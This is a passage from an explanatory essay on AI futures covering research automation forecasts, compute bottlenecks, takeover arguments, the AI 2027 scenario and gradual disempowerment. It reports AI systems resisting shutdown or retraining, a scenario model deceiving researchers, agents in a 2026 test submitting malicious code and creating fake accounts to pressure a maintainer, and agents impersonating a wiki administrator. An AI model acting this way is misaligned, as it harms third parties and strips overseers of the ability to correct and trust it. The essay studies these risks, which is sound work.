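This test comes closer than TasteVal to measuring full automation, because the models had to produce the idea, write the code, interpret the results and decide when to stop. But it covers a single invention, and Epoch chose a paper that had already succeeded. Many human research projects fail, and an average team with the same budget might not have matched the paper either. The test also can't be repeated with the same paper once new models have been trained on it. Its results are compatible with METR's, because AI could double a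 company's pace while people still supply the best ideas and throw out the bad results.

### What might happen after full automation?

Forethought's simulation, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), starts at a point these models haven't reached. It assumes that a company can replace each human researcher with thirty equally capable AI systems, each thinking thirty times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. It also assumes that the number of chips stays fixed, as in Forethought's simpler model, and that nobody pauses the work to understand it, check that it is safe or satisfy a regulator.

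Three numbers drive the results:

- The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over the research. Forethought's range is 2 to 32 times the pace of 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8.
- The return to research, the ratio r in the growth equation, determines whether progress then accelerates or slows. The range is 0.4 to 3.6 and the median is 1.2, just above the tipping point of 1.
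- The distance to the limit is how much more efficient software can become before no further improvement is possible. Forethought allows for a factor of between a million and ten million billion, equal to 6 to 16 years of recent AI progress.

The simulation draws values from these ranges many times and follows the software through repeated doublings. After each doubling, r falls by a fixed amount, so that it reaches zero at the limit. In about 60% of runs, at least three years of AI progress fit into one year. At least ten years of progress fit into one year in about 20% of runs, and into four months in about 10%.

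Forethought assumes that software has supplied half of recent AI progress and more computing power the other half. With the chips fixed, all progress has to come from software, so fitting three years of overall progress into one takes six years' worth of software progress. The median initial speed-up of eight exceeds that, so three years is fairly easy to reach if the pace doesn't fall much during the year. Ten years is hard because it takes twenty years' worth of software progress. Research usually has to keep accelerating for a while, and the limit on software progress has to be far away. Forethought thinks thirty years in one would need a major new approach to AI.

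Much of this is guesswork, as Forethought admits with the phrase "garbage in, garbage out". One source for the initial speed-up was a survey of just five researchers. On average, they estimated that full automation would speed up AI progress about five times when asked for the total effect, but their estimates for each source of improvement combined to about fourteen times. Estimates of the limit are even less certain, since nobody knows how efficient the best possible learning algorithm would be. The probabilities are best read as showing that a very fast year is compatible with what researchers currently believe, not as measured frequencies.

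If Cotra is right that Anthropic's software is improving two to three times as fast as before, while people still direct the research, the bottom of Forethought's range for the first number now looks too low. This evidence from 2026 is much less useful for estimating r, because one year is too short to show whether each doubling is coming faster than the last.

Forethought leaves open when full automation will arrive. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, published the AI Futures Model, which tries to cover both the build-up to full automation and what follows. The model starts from the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people, and extends the trend until AI can do all of a company's coding. It then estimates how quickly AI's research taste will pass that of the best humans, and how far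 the feedback loop will run after that. The build-up matters because partial automation can make full automation arrive sooner.

The December version put full automation of coding about three years later than the group's earlier model had, mainly because it assumed smaller speed-ups before then. In spring 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR's later findings bear directly on the assumption of smaller speed-ups and, as Cotra notes, naively point to shorter timelines than the group had projected. The evidence fixes the date only weakly, as shown by forecasts that shift by years within months.

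### Would a shortage of chips stop the acceleration?

Both forecasts depend on how well extra research labour can make up for scarce computing power for experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, labour and computing power are substitutes, and enough labour can keep raising output even if the number of chips never changes. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the fixed supply of chips eventually limits output, just as a restaurant with one stove can only cook so much however many cooks it hires.

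The table applies the standard formula to Forethought's 900-fold increase in labour, giving labour and computing power equal weight and holding the chips fixed.

| Elasticity | Effective research effort after the increase | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 2 times | At most 2 times |
| 1 (Forethought's assumption) | 30 times | No ceiling |
| 2 (substitutes) | 240 times | No ceiling |

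These figures do not yet discount for duplicated work. With λ at 0.6, as in the earlier example, the middle row's figure falls from thirty times to about eight, which matches Forethought's median initial speed-up. In the top row, the same discount leaves research only about 1.5 times as fast, and no amount of extra AI labour would help much.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power from the record of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The two came out as substitutes in their baseline model, but as complements in a second model, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the leading AI systems. Which result is right therefore depends on whether small experiments can reveal what will work in large systems. Data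 from four companies can't settle that, especially since none of them ever increased its labour hundreds of times over while keeping the same chips.

AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* guessed that their progress would be 40% slower with a tenth of the computing power. That is a milder bottleneck than Forethought's assumption, which implies a fall of about 68% with equal weights. But a tenfold cut creates a much smaller imbalance than 900 times the labour would, and because labour and computing power are complements, the bottleneck gets worse as the imbalance grows. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who are more sceptical than Forethought, doubt that a software explosion would last for more than about a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

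Research taste complicates the dispute, because a researcher who picks better experiments gets more from the same chips. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* argues that this is why taste matters so much for automating AI research. On TasteVal's tasks, replacing the expert with Opus 5.5 was worth as much as multiplying the experimental computing power by 2.3. An estimate based on the number of human researchers would miss such gains. But better taste can't stretch a fixed supply of computing power indefinitely, because even perfectly chosen experiments need some to run.

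It is still unclear whether the acceleration would continue without new chips. METR's results can't settle the question, because they show what AI labour achieved while Anthropic's computing power was also growing. For the next few years the question may be somewhat artificial, since companies that expect an intelligence explosion have strong reason to keep buying chips.

### Why the rest of the world may change more slowly

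Faster AI research does not automatically speed up everything else. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for a gradual transition in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They class AI with electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish three stages, each with its own limits on speed: inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products.

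Electricity is their main historical example. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after firms had redesigned their buildings, reorganised production and retrained their workers. Software is easier to install than a motor, but a hospital that adopts AI still has to change who makes decisions, who checks them and who is liable when they are wrong.

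The argument is strongest if we grant that AI research could become extremely fast. Even if a company did ten years of AI research in one, a drug trial that follows patients for five years would still take five years. A utility would still have to build power lines, and a court would still have to hear the appeal. Some knowledge also comes only from using a system in the real world, where mistakes have serious consequences and people have good reason to go slowly. Nobody could have learned how driverless cars behave in heavy traffic just by thinking harder. On this view, AI can score above humans on benchmarks for a long time while the economy stays fairly ordinary.

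*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch's employees do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye point out that benchmarks favour work that is easy to grade, and that companies sometimes train models specifically to do well on them. METR's doubling concerns the kind of progress that benchmarks capture, so it may overstate how fast AI is becoming useful for other work.

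Critics can reply that AI is already spreading much faster than electric motors did. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled and that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Part of that acceleration arises because Anthropic, which has been growing faster than OpenAI, now makes up a larger share of the total. Revenue also measures what customers pay for AI, which may differ a good deal from how much more they produce with it.

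A more serious reply is that an intelligence explosion doesn't need the wider economy to adopt anything. An AI company can give a new model to its own researchers before the public hears of it. If those researchers then build much better AI with its help, everyone else may face a far more capable system than the one they were preparing for. Narayanan and Kapoor's limits would still apply to factories and clinical trials, but they offer less protection against a change that happens mainly inside a data centre.

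The two camps agree on more than their titles suggest. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with members of the AI Futures Project in *Asterisk* magazine. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", their term for AI that can do essentially everything people can. They also agreed that if companies developed and deployed such a system in the near future, it would not be a normal technology. They still disagree, mainly about how soon that could happen.

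Expert forecasts of AI progress are spread across decades. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting contests) when AI would outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Among those assuming that this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the institute published in June.

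The respondents answered before METR and TasteVal published their results, and "every occupation" is a demanding standard. An AI that could automate AI research might still be worse than a good barrister or therapist, so someone could consistently expect near-full automation of AI research by the end of 2027 and this broader milestone around 2050. But they would have to explain why two decades of automated research would not produce a competent AI barrister sooner.

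## How could an AI take control from people?

The argument that AI could seize control has four steps: capable AI systems will pursue goals, those goals may be bad, power is useful for most goals, and one system or alliance could gain more power than anyone can resist. Nick Bostrom set out much of this case in *Superintelligence*. The most pessimistic version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) concludes that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, the expected outcome is human extinction.

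### Why an AI would pursue goals

An AI pursues a goal, in the sense used here, if it steers towards a particular result despite obstacles. It doesn't need feelings or desires to do this. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which keeps playing towards a win whatever its opponent does. An AI that ran an engineering project for a year would need similar persistence, because suppliers would fail and plans would go wrong. Companies want AI that can do such work, so they deliberately train for persistence.

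An AI could pursue a goal stubbornly during a task and drop it when the task ends, as a builder works on a bridge and then goes home. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that people could get superhuman results from many specialised AI services, each with a narrow task and an end date, without building any agent that makes plans for the world as a whole. The usual reply is that competition will push companies to hand over longer and vaguer projects, which leave more of the planning to the AI. That seems right, but it only shows that AI will pursue goals within a project. For the takeover argument to hold, the AI must also either have an aim that lasts from one project to the next or be given a single project big enough to bring it into conflict with people.

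### Why intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, a goal pursued for its own sake. The same planning skill can serve many different goals. For example, if a programmer reversed the scoring in the chess program Stockfish, it would become just as skilled at losing.

Understanding what is right may not make anyone care about it, just as a good con artist understands his victims' feelings very well without caring about them. Some philosophers disagree, and think that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover moral truths and act on them.

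A more practical objection is that the thesis only describes what is possible, and developers don't choose goals at random. They train AI on human writing and reward the behaviour they like. MIRI replies that training selects for behaviour, and that many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but people ended up with rough substitutes for that goal, such as a taste for sugar and fat. Those tastes served their purpose until people invented junk food. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, add the example of sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. They expect an AI's goals to depart from its training just as unpredictably once it has new options.

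The comparison with evolution is limited because evolution had no designer to foresee junk food or correct mistakes, while AI developers can test a model on millions of cases and retrain it. Dog breeders, who also select on purpose, have mostly got the temperaments they wanted, but dogs have never become smarter than their breeders. Evolution shows that selection can produce unintended goals, but it tells us little about how often AI training will do so. How much a small error would matter depends on how fragile human values are.

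### Why many goals make power useful

Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different final goals make the same intermediate steps useful. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2008, and Bostrom later listed five such steps: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, points out that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it has been switched off. So an AI could resist being switched off even if it didn't fear death. It could also resist retraining, since a system with new goals would no longer work towards the old ones. MIRI concludes that if an AI becomes powerful before it has the right goals, people may be unable to correct them.

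Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a capable AI would not necessarily seek power. A shopkeeper might profit from owning the whole street, but she doesn't burn down her neighbours' shops, because she has scruples and could go to prison. An AI with a modest goal might also gain too little from extra power to justify the risk.

Seeking power becomes less risky for an AI as it gets stronger, and more power makes even a modest goal slightly more certain to be achieved. This is a serious problem if the AI cares only about success, but if it also cares about honesty or deferring to people, those concerns could outweigh a small gain in certainty. Instrumental convergence is a good reason to expect an AI to be tempted to seek power, but whether it would give in depends on what else training has taught it to value.

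A superintelligence might also fight people even if it could gain by trading with them. The economist David Ricardo showed that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But MIRI points out that the stronger party has no reason to trade when it gains more by replacing the weaker one, as people did when they replaced horses with cars.

### When a lead becomes decisive

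Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to allow complete world domination. Whoever has one could form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could be an AI, a dictatorship or a democratic world government, so the word doesn't imply a bad outcome. Not everyone with a large advantage uses it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and didn't try to conquer the world. Bostrom thinks an AI might have fewer reasons to hold back, since it wouldn't need the continued support of voters, officials and generals.

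MIRI suggests picturing a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people do. In one week they could do almost two centuries of thinking. Experiments would still take time, but MIRI expects the AI to work like the designers of space probes, who run simulations and plan carefully because each real test is slow and expensive.

Many critics doubt that intelligence would give an AI enough power to take control, because the cleverest people rarely rule countries and wars depend on factories, soldiers and cooperation. An AI could gain such resources by earning money, persuading people to help it, or receiving factories and weapons from governments that wanted an edge over their rivals. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with several hundred men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later, largely because many thousands of local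 allies fought with him and smallpox had weakened the defenders. The example supports both sides of the debate, since a small force won but could not have done so alone.

### How likely is the whole chain?

MIRI's leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments step in aggressively. Yudkowsky and Soares defend such confidence by arguing that an outcome can be predictable even when the path to it isn't. Nobody can say where each molecule of an ice cube in hot water will go, but the ice will melt. In their book, an AI called Sable escapes from its developer and eventually causes a deadly pandemic, but they offer this story only as one example of how people might lose. The comparison with ice assumes that nearly every path leads to the same outcome. Well-tested physics supports that assumption for ice, but for AI it depends on the four links, and critics have reasonable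 objections to each.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the argument for this risk into six steps, estimated the probability of each given the ones before it, and multiplied the probabilities.

| What happens by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans strategically and has advanced abilities | 65% | 65% |
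| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity as a whole has lost power | 40% | 5% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5% |

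In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The original figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the first two steps look much more likely in 2026 than they did in 2021. Setting the probability of both to 100% and leaving the others unchanged gives an overall estimate of about 10%.

Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps makes it easier to see where people disagree, but it can mislead. Yudkowsky has long complained that almost anything looks unlikely when split into enough stages, because people hesitate to assign any stage a probability near 100%. Six steps at 90% each come to 53%. The list also leaves out other ways to reach the same outcome. Using the same steps, Soares, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, got about 77%, while Thorstad, the critic of the singularity hypothesis, got about 0.00002%. Because careful readers reach such different totals,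 the steps are more useful than the total.

### AI 2027

The best-known attempt to describe a takeover in detail is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In their story, an American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, steals one of its models. By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and makes progress about fifty times as fast as people would alone. Its training rewarded success and the appearance of honesty more reliably than actual honesty. Researchers find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them and plans to make its successor loyal to itself. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using it while DeepCent is about two months behind.

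In the "race" ending, the committee carries on after some superficial fixes. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which wins the government's trust with excellent advice and gains more and more authority. America and China build robot factories and weapons under the direction of their AIs. The two AIs then negotiate a peace deal and create a joint successor that is supposed to serve both countries but serves neither. In 2030, long after people have lost the ability to stop it, the successor kills humanity with biological weapons.

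In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers, catches Agent-4 lying and shuts it down. OpenBrain goes back to a weaker model and builds successors whose reasoning people can read. This leads to an obedient superintelligence, a real agreement with China and great wealth, though a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

The two endings split over whether to pause, and the speed of progress makes that decision hard. At fifty times the old pace, a two-month lead equals more than eight years of ordinary progress, so pausing looks like giving up the lead. The researchers investigating Agent-4 also fall behind by roughly a year's worth of progress every week. At twice the old pace, the same lead would equal four months, and OpenBrain would lose much less progress by stopping to investigate. Sienicki and Sienicki describe this problem as a gap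 between what AI can do and society's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt it. They admit that the two can't be measured in a common unit, and that a widening gap doesn't by itself mean control has failed.

The slowdown ending also needs some luck. Agent-4 has to leave evidence that people can find, and the government has to merge rival companies' computing power with OpenBrain's so that OpenBrain keeps its lead. As with any detailed story, the exact events in *AI 2027* are much less likely than the general danger they illustrate.

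### One system or many?

In the race ending, the American and Chinese AI systems take over the world by combining against the people who built them as rivals. A common objection is that having many AIs would make the world safer, because they would keep one another in check. Markets and courts already get useful behaviour out of selfish people, and an AI might expose a rival's plot for its own benefit.

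Having AIs keep one another in check works less well if they aren't separate. Thousands of agents may be copies of three or four models, and copies with the same goals have little reason to compete. AIs with different goals could also make deals that leave people out. They might respect one another's property because each could retaliate, but that protects people only while people can also retaliate or have something to offer. Variety among AIs therefore helps most early on, when humans are still useful allies.

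A single AI system usually needs a fast takeoff to take control, since otherwise rivals catch up. Many AIs could take control after a slow takeoff, as people put AIs in charge of more companies and weapons until some of those AIs act together. This process would probably include early failures that people could learn from, but each country might keep deploying systems it has doubts about for fear of falling behind.

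AI agents have already cooperated in ways their developers didn't intend. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to solve tasks together. They impersonated an administrator with an almost identical username containing one Cyrillic letter. Moody objects to the word "rogue" because it attributes human motives to software and obscures other important issues. The agents were working on assigned tasks, and nothing in his account suggests that they were seeking power for themselves.

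### Survival without power

A successful AI takeover could leave people alive, and even prosperous. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses any meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way to regain it.

It takes further argument to show that an AI takeover would lead to human extinction. People live in many different places and circumstances, so some might survive a disaster that destroyed governments and cities. An AI that had already taken control would need some reason to kill the survivors. MIRI argues that indifference would be enough, just as builders clear crabgrass from a construction site without hating it.

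Others think an AI with even a slight concern for people would spare them. Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could collect the rest would give up almost nothing by leaving the planet alone. Yudkowsky answers that a billionaire won't give you $77 just because it is a tiny part of his fortune. That is a good answer if the AI doesn't care about people at all, but a much weaker one if it cares even a little. Training on human writing might leave it with that much concern, though nobody knows how likely that is.

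People lose control either way, but survivors could keep their families, languages and art, and some human values would persist. All of this would last only as long as the AI allowed it. Carlsmith still gave a 95% probability that disempowerment on this scale would be an existential catastrophe, because nearly everything beyond the survivors' own lives would be used for purposes that people hadn't chosen.

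### Evidence from current AI systems

In July 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. The agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had given them internet access and turned off some safeguards to see what they could do. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the unsanctioned action occurred in 10 of 122 runs, and staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the figure for its own model, Claude Mythos 5, at 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in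 AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. UK AISI found that Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person. Newer Claude models attacked less often but remarked more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how they would behave if they believed the situation was real.

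These results support the second link in the takeover argument, because a model that could recognise harm often went ahead anyway. They also fit the third link in a limited way, because an ordinary task made unauthorised access to other people's software useful. But they are not evidence of a lasting aim or a wish for power, and the test removed some protections that a public product would have.

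Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of misalignment in its models leading to catastrophe was low as of July, partly because severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely and safeguards would probably catch other problems. METR reviewed that argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because alignment training or safeguards had worked. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could veto the review, though the reviewers say they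 changed none of their conclusions.

A safety judgement that relies on a model's weak capabilities becomes less reassuring as models get stronger. One limitation Anthropic lists for its own assessment is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Better tests would help, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI might try to seize control. Companies run alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at those tests.

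MIRI thinks that no test of a weaker system can settle how a superintelligence would behave. An AI that can't take control has good reason to behave well, whatever its goals. Giving someone power in a board game while they know you are watching won't show whether they would abuse real power. Critics reply that engineers always have to move from tests to real use, and that a difference between the two matters only if there is a specific reason to think it will change the result. There would be such a reason if an AI hid its aims until it could act on them. Without hidden aims, careful tests of one generation should reveal a good deal about the next, especially if capabilities grow gradually.

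Bad behaviour in today's models is therefore more informative about superintelligence than good behaviour is. The July incident is evidence that current training can leave a capable model ready to harm people, and greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily fix that. Good behaviour would have been less informative, because the model could have been trustworthy or could have recognised the test.

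## Could people lose control without anyone taking it?

AI systems that never sought power could still end up with most of it if people kept handing them the work that gives people influence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen through steady progress, without a sudden jump in ability or AIs plotting together.

They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well so far for two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems have also needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, so even a ruler who cared nothing for his subjects had to keep them fed and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this need matters more than deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it. If AI does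 the work better and more cheaply, the need weakens, and votes and strikes lose much of their force.

### The economy

Pay for labour has made up around 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People produce most goods, and the money they earn by doing so lets them decide most of what gets produced. A café, for example, sells coffee because its customers have money, and they have it mostly because somebody needs their work.

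Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to tasks that machines couldn't do. AI that could do nearly all cognitive work would leave few such tasks. Firms would have strong reasons to use it, since training a person takes years, copying a trained AI takes only computing power, and employers owe an AI no minimum wage. People might also stop learning a trade they expected AI to take over, which would make the takeover more likely.

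Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and pays 60 of them in wages. AI then raises output to 1,000, while prices and every worker's pay stay the same. Nobody earns less, but the wage share falls from 60% to 6%. A general strike would once have stopped nearly all production, but now it would stop very little because AI does most of the work. The government also depends less on workers for revenue. If it taxes all income at 30%, taxes on wages still raise 18 units, but total revenue grows from 30 to 300. A government that ruined its workers would once have lost 60% of its revenue, but now it would lose 6%.

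Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, because people stay well off but lose their say over what the economy does. Absolute disempowerment would mean people struggling to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. In the example, that would begin if rent and food prices rose tenfold while wages stayed at 60.

Wages may give little warning of either. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages grow while AI takes over the early tasks, then collapse before AI can do every task.

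### Culture and the state

Harmful ideas have always depended on people to spread them, so a belief that destroyed the communities holding it eventually had no one left to pass it on. Once AI systems write, recommend and consume much of the world's culture, an idea could keep spreading among them no matter how much it harmed people.

Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts entered the training data of later models. Some models from other companies now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and companies usually adjust their public models to suppress it. The case shows a pattern spreading because machines reproduce it easily, but also people noticing and intervening.

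States have depended on people even more directly. Governments needed educated workers and willing soldiers, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police who will obey him, and they may refuse to shoot at a crowd that includes their relatives. AI could replace taxpayers, soldiers and officials at about the same time, and help a government break up protests before they grow. Elections might continue while politicians rely on AI to draft, interpret and carry out laws.

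The best real-world evidence comes from rentier states, which live largely on oil or similar income and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the AI version of this problem "the intelligence curse". In *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, Collins summarizes their thesis as the claim that states and companies won't care about people they don't need. Norway is one exception to the pattern. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. This shows that institutions that exist before the money arrives can survive it, although oil never replaced Norway's workers, soldiers or police.

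### How one loss speeds the next

The state may restrain companies, and public opinion may restrain the state, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between these systems can just as easily do harm. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to shape the law and public attitudes to smoking. If AI companies came to earn most of the economy's income, they could do the same on a larger scale, and friendlier laws would increase their income further.

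Fixing the problem in one part of society can also move it to another. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on them. If the state protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar loop inside institutions, in which officials who see human deliberation as slow and costly delegate more to AI, then lose the skill to judge its decisions, and eventually can't contest them. Each step is plausible, but institutions can deliberately maintain those skills, as airlines do by making pilots practise flying by hand.

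In these scenarios, people could lose control even if nobody wants that to happen. Firms face the same pressure to keep up as countries, since a firm that insists on human managers may lose customers to a faster rival.

### What ownership, transfers and votes would restore

Forethought researcher Tom Davidson doubts the economic part of the argument. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (Davidson, 2025), he points out that if AIs don't earn wages, all the income they generate goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Competition doesn't obviously change this, because an owner can let her AIs run a business unsupervised and still keep the profits. If AIs did earn wages, he thinks people could easily tax them at more than 50%.

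The wage example shows what such measures could achieve, assuming that workers own no capital at first.

| | Workers' income | Share of output |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| After AI, wages only | 60 of 1,000 | 6% |
| After AI, wages plus a quarter of all capital income | 295 of 1,000 | about 30% |
| After AI, wages plus transfers of 540 | 600 of 1,000 | 60% |

If workers owned a quarter of the capital, they would be almost five times as rich as before, but their share of total income would be half what it was. To restore the full share through transfers, the government would have to collect about 57% of all non-wage income, and workers would then depend on those payments for nine-tenths of their income. Davidson suggests giving everyone capital and requiring them by law to invest it and live off the returns. People would then not have to fight over payments every year,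 though a later government could still change the law.

Jan Kulveit replied in the comments that property rights feel secure in Britain and America only because the state enforces them, so relying on ownership means relying more heavily on the state. Choosing what to own is also hard when the economy is changing quickly. David Duvenaud, one of his co-authors, told Robert Wiblin that English aristocrats had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kulveit adds that Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, although the king has almost no say over them.

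Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power peacefully. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave up power partly because they knew this. Aristocrats are the better comparison, and many of them stayed comfortable for generations, which fits relative disempowerment much better than absolute disempowerment.

Voting could restore more control than either measure, because a person's vote doesn't shrink with her share of income. A government that still obeyed elections could tax, redistribute and ban as voters wished. But democracies have always needed their citizens' work as well as their votes, so nobody knows how well voting would protect people's control if their work were no longer needed.

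### Two related accounts

The idea of a slow loss of control is older than the 2025 paper. In *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) described how it could happen. Trial and error works well on goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime, but badly on the goals people care about, such as preventing crime. As AI gets better at meeting the measurable goals, the gap between the two grows. In his scenario, police forces create a false sense of security, and companies profit by manipulating their customers. People keep patching the measures until the system is too complicated for them to understand. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because many people really are getting richer.

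In the second half of Christiano's story, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake and behave well as long as that helps them gain it. Then a war or cyberattack causes many automated systems to fail at once. Generals might then give orders that have no effect.

Christiano explained in the comments that his slow failure might leave people only a brief time to act, with a robot takeover perhaps a year or so after things go badly wrong. Carl Shulman, who also writes about AI risk, thought the in-between state was unstable. He thought that if AI were fairly well aligned, people would use it to align the next systems better and undo the damage, but if they had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly everything else.

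In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes a different, accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse it can't recover from. In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has ruined public debate, and household devices have become easy to hack. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents, markets crash, and governments that nobody trusts can't restore order or prevent wars.

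The institutions in Kasirzadeh's scenario break down, so the signs to look for would be blackouts and bank failures. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes institutions that may run very efficiently without serving people, and the sign there would perhaps be record growth.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic supports her claim that shocks spread, but most economies recovered, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

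### Does the argument need misaligned AI?

Davidson thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. If AI were aligned, presidents and company heads could ask truthful, superhuman advisers where events were leading. These leaders would be few enough to reach a deal and would badly want to avoid losing everything. He can imagine all humans losing power despite aligned AI, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

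Kulveit answers that an AI can be aligned in the ordinary sense, doing what its developer wants, without serving humanity. A government's AIs might serve the state as an institution, in which case officials could end up approving decisions they no longer shape. The AIs might instead serve the president personally, which would turn a republic into a dictatorship. Mowshowitz goes further in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, treating disempowerment as the default even if each AI is aligned to its user and developer.

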